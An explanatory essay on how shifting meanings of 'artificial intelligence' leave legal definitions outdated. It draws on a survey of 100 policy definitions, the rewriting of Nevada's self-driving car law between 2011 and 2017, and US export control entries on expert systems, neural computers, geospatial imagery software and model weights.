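# How changing meanings of artificial intelligence make laws and safety commitments go out of date

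## What "artificial intelligence" has meant, and how rules depend on the word

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for computer systems that do things people associate with human thought, such as holding a conversation, recognising a face or diagnosing an illness, and for the research field that builds them. Governments write laws about AI, companies make public promises about it, and business partners put the term into contracts. Each of these texts applies only to what its wording covers. That wording stays the same after the text is enacted or signed, while engineers change how they build the systems and people change what they call them. A rule can therefore no longer match the systems it was written for, even though nobody has edited it. It is not obvious how often this happens or how much harm it does.

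### Seventy years of one name

The mathematician John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a funding request for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In that request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) guessed that much of human thought consists of "manipulating words according to rules of reasoning". They hoped for machines that could use language, form concepts and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the phrase was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy needed one name for a diverse set of projects and wanted to avoid association with cybernetics, the neighbouring field around Norbert Wiener. Bender is a severe critic of the industry, but the proposal's list of topics supports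 her point that the projects were diverse, ranging from programming languages to artificial neurons to machines that improve themselves.

For the next few decades "AI" chiefly meant symbolic programs, in which a programmer represents a problem with symbols and writes explicit rules for manipulating them. A typical example was the General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell wrote in 1957. At each step it compared its current position with the goal and searched for a move that would reduce the difference. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, was much simpler. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and returned a stock reply, so that the word "mother" produced a request to hear more about the family. Funders lost patience after two discouraging reports, one in the United States in 1966 and one in Britain in 1973. Researchers call such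 periods of reduced funding "AI winters". Bender notes that work on speech, images and planning continued through them, often without the AI label.

In the 1980s, a business that bought "AI" usually bought an expert system. *A.I. go by many names* (Dahlke, 2024) describes these as programs that make recommendations by applying fixed rules of inference to a curated store of human knowledge. A medical system might hold thousands of rules of the form "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this disease", and somebody had to get each one from a doctor and type it in.

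In machine learning, developers supply examples instead of rules, and an algorithm extracts the patterns. The most successful kind uses neural networks, which are layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections whose strengths are adjusted during training. Neural networks are nearly as old as the field, since Frank Rosenblatt described an early learning network in 1958. But *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) recounts that the symbolic school mocked and ostracised them for much of the field's history. After 2010, neural networks produced impressive results in image recognition and translation, which became known to the public as "artificial intelligence". In *Defining “AI”*, the law professor Margot Kaminski repeats a joke that computer scientists call it AI to impress executives and machine learning when they talk to each other. Between about 1985 and 2015,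 the typical system called AI changed from one that follows rules written by people to one that finds patterns in data.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and in everyday speech "AI" soon meant generative models, which learn from large collections of text or images and produce new ones. More recently people have used it for agents, systems in which such a model carries out a task of many steps by writing and running code or operating other software. The older meanings are still in use, so a lawyer who asks what "AI" covers will find several, with the newest the most prominent. Bender's list of what people called AI in 2025 includes chess programs, recommendation systems, and software that matches photographs of faces or predicts the shape of proteins.

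### The AI effect

Technologies also stop being called AI. In AI100's *Defining AI* (2016), a Stanford study panel described how people get used to a new technology as it comes into common use, stop calling it AI, and apply the name to something newer. This is usually called the "AI effect". For example, Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, recalls that early AI researchers worked hard on programs that could factor polynomials and integrate functions. They succeeded so well that computer scientists reclassified the subject as part of algorithm design. Similarly, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed the win to brute calculation, and Kasparov called the machine "as intelligent as an alarm clock".

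People in the field have long joked about this. O'Toole dates fifteen versions of the joke between 1971 and 2017, ten of them from the 1980s, the decade of the expert system. Writers usually credit the best-known version, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, a personal page of adages, Tesler says his original wording was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, while the misquotation is about how the field labels its software.

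There is some experimental evidence, though it bears more on Tesler's version than on the popular one. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Paul Weitzel cites a 2023 experiment by Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin. One group of participants read about recent advances in AI and another read about trees. Both groups were then asked how essential various attributes, from doing calculations to feeling love, are to being human. Those who had read about AI gave more weight to the attributes that machines lack. Weitzel takes this as validation of the AI effect. The finding is related, but the participants were judging what makes someone human. A court would need to know whether a given program still counts as AI, which the experiment did not test.

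O'Toole also suspects that the attitude behind the joke may be obsolete, which seems right, since companies apply the label to more products when it helps sell them. The term's lower limit is no clearer. The Stanford panel put a pocket calculator on the same spectrum as a human brain, differing in "scale, speed, degree of autonomy, and generality" but not in kind. A rule that uses "artificial intelligence" without defining it relies on a term whose meaning can narrow as old achievements become ordinary and broaden when the label is good marketing.

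### Scope clauses, and two ways to write them

The scope clause of a law, contract or pledge is the wording that decides which systems or actors it applies to. A definition of AI is often only one part of it. Kaminski points out that legal definitions of AI tend to be broad and that other parts of the law narrow what it covers, for instance a condition that the system must have "significant effects". *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators, similarly says that companion terms such as "developer" and "consequential decision" can matter as much as the definition of AI. A scope clause can also leave AI undefined, as in China's 2023 measures on generative AI. They apply to services that use the technology to generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and they exempt organisations that develop it without offering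 it to that public.

The exact wording of US federal statutes has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision ended the practice of courts generally accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear term. That practice had given agencies some room to update the meaning of an old word. Adams and colleagues conclude that legislators can no longer leave this work to agencies. That goes a little far, since Congress can still give an agency express power to define a term, though it must now do so in the statute's text. Legislators also borrow heavily from one another. The first legal definition of AI came before Congress only in 2018, in a defence bill, and the handbook traces almost every definition in current or proposed law to one of four families, so a weakness in one of the originals can recur in many laws and bills.

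Dahlke uses the light bulb to separate what a technology is for from how it works, and the same example shows the main choice in drafting a rule. Suppose a housing code requires landlords to fit a tungsten-filament bulb on every staircase. This is a technology-based definition because it specifies how the light is made. Once LEDs replace filaments, a landlord who lights the stairs well with LEDs is in breach. The code could instead use a function-based definition and require any lamp that lights the stairs well enough for people to walk down them safely. That wording would cover LEDs without amendment, though it might also allow an oil lamp.

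In rules about AI, a technology-based definition might name neural networks or a given amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A function-based definition might name driving a car or deciding who gets a job. A 2022 Israeli government paper, which Weitzel reprints in part, uses "functional" differently, for definitions that compare a machine with human reasoning. Those are better kept apart from function-based definitions, because it is much harder to establish whether software reasons like a person than whether it drives a car. Lawyers disagree about whether technology-based or function-based definitions last longer.

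Either kind of definition can be under-inclusive, leaving out systems the rule was meant to cover, or over-inclusive, covering systems it was not meant to. Weitzel measures both errors by power, so an over-inclusive definition covers weak systems and an under-inclusive one leaves out powerful ones. This measure suits rules about dangerous capabilities, but it suits a rule on hiring less well, because a crude scoring program can treat applicants as unfairly as a sophisticated one. It is better to judge a definition by the purpose of the rule.

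A single definition can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. A law that covers machines that seem human would include ELIZA, a program whose whole script fit on a page and a half, but miss a powerful system whose abilities don't resemble a person's. Which error is worse depends on what the law regulates. Weitzel would accept an over-inclusive definition for autonomous weapons, where the worst outcome is that a developer engineers around the rule, and an under-inclusive one for telemarketing, where missing a system means some extra phone calls.

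### How a definition goes stale

A definition is stale when it no longer covers the systems its drafters meant it to cover, because the technology or the usage of the word has changed. The simplest case is a definition that names a technique engineers later abandon. Weitzel imagines a law against abusive synthetic images that defines AI by generative adversarial networks, a method in which one network produces pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. In 2018 that law would have covered a common way of making such images. By 2024 most image generators used diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The law would not have covered them, even though the harm to the people in the pictures would have been the same.

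Other definitions rely on a measurable proxy. Legislators cannot easily measure how dangerous a model is, so they pick a number that seems to rise with the danger, such as the cost of training. That number is easy to check, but it may stop tracking the danger. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered only models above both a certain amount of training compute and a training cost of $100 million. Less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed several leading American models in mathematics and coding at a reported training cost of about $5.5 million. That figure somewhat understates what DeepSeek spent, because it covers only the computing time for training and leaves out earlier research. Still, the release gave reason to doubt a threshold set in dollars.

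The third route is for people to redefine the word, which can happen without any change in the technology. Sometimes nobody in particular is responsible, as with the AI effect. Sometimes official bodies do it openly. After ChatGPT appeared, drafters came under pressure to amend definitions based on what AI systems could do, to make sure they covered generative models. According to Adams and colleagues, the definition of "automated decision system" in the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill in Congress, did not need amending. Congress never passed the bill, however, so nobody had to apply the definition. Redefinition is more awkward when the party that made a promise also controls what its words mean. A company that promises to test its "frontier" models, and decides which models count as frontier, can reduce the number it has to test without breaking its promise.

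A definition that looks outdated does not necessarily leave a gap in the law. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, so no model ever avoided regulation by falling below its $100 million threshold. In other cases, a second phrase in the scope clause may cover what the first one misses, or the excluded systems may be harmless. To show that a rule failed, one has to identify something that mattered and that the rule either missed or wrongly covered.

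### A hundred definitions

Weitzel's survey in the *Wayne Law Review* gives the broadest picture of how officials define AI. It covers 100 laws, regulations, national strategies and international agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. Weitzel searched news reports, tracking services, law firms' client alerts, think tanks and individual countries for policies that were in force or formally adopted and dealt specifically with AI. Weitzel coded every word of each definition by hand and grouped the words by theme, so that "learning" and "adapting", for example, count as one element. A definition can contain several elements.

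| What the policy contains | Policies out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No definition of AI | 32 |
| Autonomy or decision-making | 54 |
| Learning or adapting | 46 |
| Generating output | 42 |
| Mimicry of humans | 36 |
| A specific architecture or technique | 17 |

The 32 without a definition include the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI safety summit in 2023. They also include China's measures on generative AI, which shows that a document can set its scope without defining AI. Some omissions were deliberate. UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, declined to adopt a single definition because such a definition "would need to change over time".

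Of the seventeen policies that name a technique, seven mention statistical modelling, six mention neural networks and the rest refer to machine learning. These are the most likely to go out of date if methods change, though some also cover techniques they don't name. A Canadian bill of 2022, for example, listed genetic algorithms, neural networks and machine learning, then added "or another technique".

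The 36 that rely on mimicry face a different problem, the AI effect. The US Defense Department's AI strategy refers to tasks that "normally require human intelligence". Once software does a task every day, that task may no longer normally require human intelligence. Austria's strategy avoids this problem by referring to tasks that have required human cognition in the past.

Weitzel finds that a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions under which a sundial would count as AI. (The article's introduction uses a dollar-store calculator as the example instead.) The argument relies on words such as "engineered", which a dictionary explains as designed and built using scientific principles, as a sundial is. Most judges would probably resist such a literal reading. If Kaminski is right that something other than the definition of AI determines what a law covers, a loose definition may also do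 little harm, because sundials aren't used to make decisions such as who gets a loan.

The counts are rough. Weitzel coded the texts alone and describes the collection as "not a comprehensive list". Despite the stated criterion, it includes several texts that were only proposals, among them the Canadian bill and a Turkish one. Two entries for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many governments have copied, contain the same definition, and so do two African Union documents. Many of the hundred are non-binding strategies. The survey also covers a single point in time, so it can show that a definition is loose but not that it has aged. A definition that would cover a sundial today would also have covered one when it was written. To see ageing, one has to follow a single rule over several years.

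## Nevada's self-driving car law, rewritten twice in six years

In 2011 Nevada became the first state to authorise self-driving cars, according to Stinnesbeck's briefing for the legislature's research staff. The bill, AB 511, passed the Assembly by 36 votes to 6 and the Senate by 20 to 1 (LegiScan, *NV AB511*, 2011), and became law that June. The following year, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) narrowed the bill's definition of an autonomous vehicle by regulation. Legislators replaced the definition in 2013 and again in 2017.

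### The 2011 wording, tried on three cars

AB 511 defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" and did so "without the active intervention" of a human operator, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011). A separate section, *NRS 482A.020* (2011), defined artificial intelligence as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". The definition of the vehicle was based partly on function, since the car had to drive itself, and partly on technology, since the word "and" meant it had to use all three listed components.

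The list reads like a description of one particular car. While the bill was still in committee, Ryan Calo, a legal scholar at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), discussed it in a post on the centre's blog, *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*. Calo guessed that an October 2010 article about Google's self-driving cars had prompted the bill, because the legislature had filed the article among its exhibits. Calo welcomed the bill but called its definition "unclear, even circular". Cars already on sale did some of the driving themselves, and legislators surely did not intend the state to test and certify the Lexus LS 460L, which could park itself. Calo did not explain the circularity, but presumably meant that the bill defined an autonomous car as one that drives itself, without specifying how much of the driving it must do.

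A court would probably have found that Nevada's definition of an autonomous vehicle did not cover a car with adaptive cruise control, which uses radar or a camera to keep a steady gap to the car in front. The system has sensors and fits the law's definition of AI, because a computer that slows down when the car ahead brakes is mimicking a driver. But it does not normally need GPS, and the driver still steers, which is surely active intervention. The Lexus would probably have been left out too, since its driver had to control the speed with the brake while the car steered into the space. Calo did not discuss the words about active intervention, which make the definition of an autonomous vehicle less sweeping than the post suggests. Still, carmakers had reason to want more certainty than a probable win in court.

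The 2011 definition had a worse problem for the drafters, because it would have missed a car that drives itself without GPS, which is exactly what the legislature wanted to regulate. Such a car can work out where it is by comparing what its cameras and laser scanners pick up with a stored map. It would not necessarily have been illegal, since Calo thought self-driving should be lawful wherever no law forbids it, but it would have been on the road without the safety standards, insurance rules and approved test sites that the bill provided for.

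The definition covered a fully driverless taxi if it used GPS. But whether anyone was allowed to run one depended on other words, mainly "operator" and "driver", and those took the longest to fix.

### The repairs of 2012 and 2013

The DMV dealt with ordinary cars first. Its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), numbered R084-11, took effect on 1 March 2012, less than nine months after AB 511 became law. The department said it would interpret "autonomous vehicle" to exclude cars with driver-assistance systems, including adaptive cruise control, parking assistance, emergency braking and several others it listed. A car with such systems, like the Lexus, counted as autonomous only if it also had "artificial intelligence and technology" that could carry out all the mechanical operations of driving without a person's active control or continuous monitoring.

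The word "or" in that test was a late change. The department's October 2011 draft, *Proposed Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles*, used the phrase "active control and continuous monitoring". A car that steered and braked itself while its driver kept watch would arguably have met the draft test, because it operated without the driver's active control. Under the final wording, a car must also operate without the driver's continuous monitoring. The draft had also replaced GPS with "other technology". But the statute still named GPS, and a department cannot delete a word from a statute by interpreting it, so the gap for cars without GPS remained.

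Only Nevada's legislature, which meets in regular session every other year, could close it. In 2013 Senator Moises Denis sponsored SB 313, which the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers supported. Curt Augustine of the Alliance told senators in March that the bill drew on the DMV's regulation and on newer laws in Florida and California, according to the *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013). The *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Transportation* (2013) record that in May his colleague Alfredo Alonso said the problems had been mainly with the definition and called the subject "a moving target".

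SB 313 dropped the list of components. Under the new section, *NRS 482A.025* (2014), the test was whether technology installed on a car had "the capability to drive the motor vehicle" without a human operator's active control or monitoring. The section excluded a list of driver-assistance features, much like the DMV's, unless any of them, alone or combined with others, let the car drive without control or monitoring. So if engineers later combined lane keeping and adaptive cruise control into a system that needed no driver, the law would cover it without amendment. With the component list gone, the law also covered a self-driving car without GPS.

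The carmakers also wanted a clear boundary because, with a vague definition, SB 313's financial requirement might have applied to a manufacturer testing a new parking system. The bill required anyone testing an autonomous vehicle to provide $5 million in insurance, cash or a bond. The DMV had asked for $1 million to $3 million, depending on fleet size. Alonso wanted the bill's requirement to stop hobbyists from converting cars in their garages.

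The statutory definition of artificial intelligence lasted two years. Legislators almost certainly repealed it in SB 313, although the evidence is indirect. SB 313 became chapter 377 of the 2013 statutes, according to LegiScan's *NV SB313* (2013), and that chapter repealed the companion definition of "sensors", according to the note at *NRS 482A.050* (2015). By the time of the next amendment, *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017), AI was no longer among the chapter's defined terms. The 2015 index to the chapter still lists AI, but it also lists "sensors", so it evidently keeps the titles of repealed sections.

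The phrase "artificial intelligence" remained a little longer in Nevada's ban on texting while driving, which exempted people in cars that drove autonomously "through the use of artificial-intelligence software". In 2017 legislators cut those words and kept the rest of the exemption, with no obvious loss. Nevada has since defined AI again, for emergency management, in AB 325, which the governor signed in May 2025 according to Plural Policy's *AB 325* (2025). The law bars utilities from relying on AI alone when deciding to cut off service in a disaster. The Nevada Legislature's amended text defines AI as "a machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and does not mention mimicking people.

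There is no sign that the 2011 wording did any harm before Nevada fixed it. AB 511 left the detailed requirements to regulations, and the DMV's regulations excluded driver assistance from the day they took effect, so the state never had reason to demand a certificate for a self-parking Lexus. The GPS gap stayed open until 2013, but nobody seems to have used it. Google got the first test plates, as Smith notes in *How an (Autonomous Driving) Bill Becomes Law (Video)*, and Audi also got an early licence. Companies like these wanted the state's permission, so they had little reason to argue that the law did not apply to them. At the 2013 hearings, the carmakers' witnesses complained about the definition but named no car that the state had wrongly regulated or failed to regulate.

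### Driverless taxis and a borrowed scale

Nevada law did not accommodate driverless taxis until 2017. Under the 2012 regulation, a certified car could run with nobody inside, but the person who "causes the autonomous vehicle to engage" was its operator, and legally its driver, even if they were not in the car. Read literally, this would have made a passenger who got into an empty taxi and pressed the start button responsible for its traffic offences. The passenger would also have needed a special endorsement on their driving licence.

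SB 313 introduced a different obstacle. David Goldwater, representing Google, warned the Assembly committee that the bill's references to a "human operator" could be read as requiring one even after testing had ended. The text that legislators replaced in 2017 suggests that his concern was justified. It required every autonomous vehicle, tested or operated, to have a way of alerting the human operator to take manual control if the technology failed, which serves no purpose when nobody is in the car.

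AB 69, signed by the governor in June 2017, dealt with both problems (Plural Policy, *AB 69*, 2017). Under the act, a passenger who starts a fully autonomous vehicle is not its driver unless the passenger also owns it. The vehicle may run empty if it can reach a reasonably safe state, for example by stopping, when its system fails. The act also created a permit for companies that sell rides in these vehicles. The problems had come from related terms, not from the definition of an autonomous vehicle, which had covered the taxi since 2011.

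Legislators needed finer categories to separate cars that can run empty from cars that need a person on hand, so they adopted a scale called SAE J3016 from SAE International, a private association of engineers. Since AB 69, Nevada has defined an autonomous vehicle as one whose system is designed to work at level 3, 4 or 5 of that scale. At level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it signals. At level 4, the car doesn't need a person to take over, but it still drives itself only in certain conditions, such as in one city in good weather. A level 5 car can drive itself wherever a human could drive. Nevada calls levels 4 and 5 "fully autonomous".

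| Wording | Adaptive cruise control | Self-driving car without GPS | Driverless taxi with GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 statute | Probably not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2012 regulation | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 2013 amendment | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2017 amendment | Not covered | Covered | Covered, as fully autonomous |

Referring to an outside standard gave Nevada a graded scale in terms that manufacturers already used, which answers Calo's complaint that autonomous driving "exists on a spectrum". It also made the statute harder to read, because anyone who wants to know what an "automated driving system" is must now look it up in J3016, which SAE wrote to describe systems and not to assign legal duties. Legislators do not control J3016. An SAE committee of volunteers, many from carmakers and suppliers, revises it and published new editions in 2018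 and 2021.

In the April 2026 text of Nevada's *Chapter 482A*, "SAE J3016" still means the edition of 30 September 2016, or a later one that the DMV has approved by regulation. If the law always adopted the newest edition, SAE's committee could change who needs $5 million in insurance by redrafting a paragraph. Specifying the edition prevents that, but the law can fall behind engineers' usage if the DMV does nothing. Any lag has had little effect so far, because the 2018 and 2021 editions kept the same levels and mostly clarified the terms around them.

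The line between levels 2 and 3 is a bigger worry. The 2013 wording went by what a car's technology was capable of, but since 2017 the law has gone by what the system "is designed" to do, which under J3016 depends on the manufacturer's intention. A company can build a system that handles a whole journey and still keep it at level 2, outside Nevada's rules on test insurance and crash reports, by telling drivers to keep watching the road. The 2011 wording might have covered such a car if it used GPS, since a driver who only watches is not actively intervening.

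It is debatable whether this is a gap. The DMV and the legislature deliberately excluded driver assistance, and the person at the wheel of a level 2 car is still its driver under ordinary traffic law. But the excluded features they listed in 2012 and 2013 were ones such as blind-spot detection and parking aids. A system that drives for an hour while its owner watches is much closer to the cars they set out to regulate.

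## Export controls that named expert systems, neural computers and one kind of neural network

US export control lists have named one AI technique after another for a quarter of a century, and some of the terms stayed on the lists for many years after they became outdated. This happened even though officials revise the lists more often than Nevada's legislators could revise their definition, which was only every other year.

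Under export controls, a seller needs a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of items that need one. Each entry has a code, such as 4D003, in which the 4 stands for computers, the D for software, and the first 0 for national security as the reason for control. Most national-security entries follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement under which more than thirty governments keep a common list of arms and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The wording of an entry is its scope clause. Software that matches no entry can usually go to most countries without a licence.

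### Two techniques on the 2001 list

In 2001 *Category 4*, the part of the US list that deals with computers, named two kinds of AI. Entry 4D003.b covered expert systems, the rule-based programs that businesses bought as AI in the 1980s, but only those with both "time dependent rules" and built-in operations for handling time. It would not have covered a medical program that inferred a disease from a list of symptoms, but it might well have covered a program that monitored a reactor and inferred that a valve was stuck when the pressure kept rising for thirty seconds after the order to open it. The list gives no reason for the condition about time, but the drafters presumably had in mind aircraft and weapons, which need software that can reason about events as they happen.

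The regulations also defined expert systems in general as systems that produced results by applying rules to data stored separately from the program. An expert system also needed at least one of three abilities: altering source code that the user had entered, providing knowledge about a class of problems in near-natural language, or acquiring the knowledge needed for its own development. This definition was based on technology, so a neural network trained to watch the same reactor would have fallen outside the entry, because it does not work by applying written rules to a store of facts.

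The Bureau dropped expert systems from the computer category some time between 2001 and September 2008. *Implementation of the 2002 Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items* (2003) removed a neighbouring paragraph, on operating systems for real-time processing, but not the one on expert systems. *December 2004 Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary Agreement Implementation* (2005) did not amend 4D003. By September 2008, an archived copy of *Category 4* had only the word "reserved" where expert systems had been. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010) then removed the whole of 4D003. The term lasted until 2013 in the international list's category for navigation and avionics. That year, the Wassenaar Arrangement deleted an entry there along with the definition of "expert systems", which suggests that no other entry still used the term.

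The deletion probably didn't remove controls on anything dangerous. The list covers software for using controlled equipment in the same category as the equipment, so an expert system written to run a controlled sonar could still need a licence as sonar software. Officials also seem to have thought the risk was low. When they lifted the stricter controls on real-time operating systems in 2003, they kept lighter anti-terrorism controls, but the 2008 computer category had no such controls on expert systems.

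Officials sometimes explain why they delete a term. In 2005 the Bureau removed the phrase "stored program controlled" from several entries on manufacturing and test equipment "because most equipment is computer controlled now". The phrase describes a machine run by a program in its memory. It had gone out of date because it had become true of almost every machine and no longer distinguished one from another. But in 2008 it was still in an entry on equipment for making disk drives, which the United States controlled for anti-terrorism reasons.

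The entry for "neural computers", 4A004.b, has lasted longer. It was listed between two other unusual designs, systolic array computers and optical computers. The regulations set no minimum speed for any of the three, although speed was the main test for ordinary digital computers. They defined a neural computer as a device built or adapted to imitate a neuron or group of neurons, distinguished by hardware that could change the strength and number of connections between its components based on earlier data.

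The legal definition of a neural computer refers to hardware, but in most of today's neural networks, the connections are numbers in memory, and general-purpose chips do arithmetic on them. A data centre that trains a chatbot therefore probably contains no neural computer in the legal sense, while a small experimental chip with artificial neurons built into its circuits might be one, however weak. The term "neural computer" sounds more current now than it did in 2001, but the entry covers almost none of the machines that run neural networks. That gap would be serious if the United States did not also control powerful chips and computers through performance limits, which apply whether or not anyone calls the hardware neural.

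Neural computers were on the US list in September 2008 and stayed there into the 2020s. As of 11 August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's general definitions do not include the term. Its absence is weak evidence of a repeal, because the Bureau often defines a term inside the one entry that uses it. It moved about a dozen definitions into such entries in 2003.

The 2003 revision also changed the controls on machines that etch and coat silicon wafers, so that they applied to a machine "based on its capabilities rather than its characteristics". When the Bureau wrote a control for modern AI software seventeen years later, it listed characteristics instead.

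### Software for finding objects in satellite pictures

On 6 January 2020 the Bureau began to require a licence for sending certain image-analysis software to any country except Canada. Only US government agencies were exempt. In *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the Bureau gave the standard justification for this type of control: that the items may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control.

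The rule created entry 0D521, which covered software "specially designed" for training a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points, such as those from a laser scanner). This was far narrower than the rule's title, which suggests that it covered any software designed to analyse pictures of the earth automatically. A convolutional network passes small filters across an image. Its early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers combine these into shapes such as a wheel or a roof.

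The software also needed all four features that the Bureau listed, which together describe a single workflow. For example, an analyst who wants to find every lorry in a set of satellite pictures uses a graphical interface to mark some lorries as positive examples and some other objects as negative ones. The software adjusts the size, colour and orientation of the marked lorries to make them more alike, then trains a deep convolutional network on the examples. It uses the trained network to search the pictures, matching the "rotational pattern" of the examples with that of objects on the ground.

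A program could do much the same job without any one of these features.

| Feature that 0D521 required | Program that would lack it |
|---|---|
| A graphical interface for picking out examples | One that the user runs with typed commands, on an existing collection of labelled pictures |
| Adjustment of the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation | One that leaves the colours as they are |
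| Training of a deep convolutional network | One that trains a vision transformer |
| Identification of objects by matching rotational patterns | One whose network recognises a lorry at any angle, without comparing rotations |

The type of network was the feature most exposed to technical change. In October 2020, nine months after the rule took effect, Google researchers introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and calculates how strongly each patch bears on the others. A program could follow every other step in 0D521 but train a vision transformer, and so fall outside the entry. Some later designs combine convolutional layers with a transformer, and lawyers could disagree about whether the entry covers them.

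Developers could avoid the other conditions with existing techniques. Programmers often train a network on rotated copies of each example so that it learns to recognise a lorry from any direction, which removes the need to turn the examples the same way. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advised that the entry probably did not cover software missing one of the four features. It also warned that splitting a program into pieces would probably not help, because the entry would likely still cover separate pieces that met the conditions when working together. Read strictly, the word "and" meant that the entry did not cover a program that handled photographs but not point clouds. The same word had made a definition in Nevada narrower than its drafters needed.

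0D521 had other limits besides the list of features. It covered software for training a network, so it did not obviously cover a trained network or a program that could only run one. US export rules also generally exempt software that is already public, so a competent team abroad could download free tools for training convolutional networks and build something similar.

0D521 was therefore under-inclusive from the first day compared with the title of its own rule, but it is less clear that this was a mistake. Under a note in the table that holds the entry, a description may identify an item by model number, or by something broader that "does not necessarily need to be company specific". Such a detailed definition suits a category that allows officials to control a single model of a single product. The four features do read like extracts from a user manual, much as Nevada's list of components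 read like a description of Google's car. If the Bureau wanted to keep one particular tool in the country, the entry may have covered exactly what it was meant to. A much wider entry could have required licences for ordinary mapping and farming software.

That defence is weaker for the graphical interface. The Bureau may have included the interface because it makes the software easier for an untrained analyst to use, but a foreign intelligence agency could do without one. Still, nobody seems to have identified a dangerous program that was exported freely from the United States because it lacked one of the four features.

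### A control with an end date

0D521 belonged to the 0Y521 series, a temporary group of entries that the Bureau created in April 2012 for items that seem to need control but fit no existing entry. A classification in this series lasts one year. The Bureau can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the United States has asked the relevant international group, in this case the Wassenaar Arrangement, to adopt the control as well. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020) gave three years as the limit, but the Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau can extend a control further by determining that this is in the interest of national security or foreign policy.

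The series lets the United States impose a control quickly on its own and then try to persuade other governments to adopt it. Their agreement matters because a control that only one country applies may just send customers to suppliers elsewhere. The United States submitted its proposal on 0D521 within the first year, but Wassenaar's members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) extended the control for a year. In 2021 the members' discussions were too limited to deal with the proposal properly, and the Bureau extended the control again, until 6 January 2023.

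Unless the Bureau acted before that date, the software would move to "EAR99", a catch-all class for items subject to the export regulations but not specified on the main list. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) describes this as the lowest level of control. Exporters can usually send EAR99 items abroad without a licence, though not to embargoed countries or recipients on government blacklists.

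The software very probably did drop to that level. The Bureau of Industry and Security has to publish any extension, and the amendment history of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table that holds these temporary entries, shows nothing after January 2022. In June 2026 the table still listed 0D521 with the 2023 date, as did the Bureau's own online copy. If the Bureau had moved the software to a permanent entry, it would probably have removed the row. That isn't conclusive, because the Bureau doesn't always remove old rows. The table still lists an epoxy for hiding components from X-rays, with an end date in November 2016. But no notice moving the software to a permanent entry has been found.

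So the control almost certainly ended because its expiry date passed, without anyone having to decide that convolutional networks were obsolete or that software for finding lorries in satellite images had become harmless. The definition had aged, since it did not cover vision transformers, but an entry with perfect wording would have lapsed on the same day. Someone who came across the row in 2026 might still mistake it for a definition that officials had abandoned because it was out of date.

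An end date helps when a definition names a technique, because the wording has less time to go out of date. 0D521 had three years, while neural computers stayed on the list for at least two decades. Officials must also review the entry if they want to keep it, which gives them a chance to update the wording, though they may not take it. Vision transformers already existed when the Bureau made its first extension, but it left the definition unchanged in both extensions. In 2022 the Bureau called the revision "merely technical" because it changed only the date.

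The drawback of an end date is that the control lapses by default. Officials can lose a useful control because diplomats ran out of time, whatever the software can do. The loss was probably small for 0D521, since the entry was so easy to avoid. It would be much larger for a well-written control on something dangerous, so the Under Secretary's power to extend controls matters more in such cases.

### The 2025 control on model weights

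In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau tried a definition that depended much less on technique. A new entry, 4E091, covered model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Convolutional networks and transformers both have weights, so a developer could not avoid the entry by switching from one to the other. The entry applied only to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

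The new entry dealt directly with trained models, which 0D521 had not clearly covered. But training a network to find lorries takes only a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, so the 2025 rule would not have brought the satellite software back under control. The definition was still technology-based, because it relied on learned weights and the amount of training.

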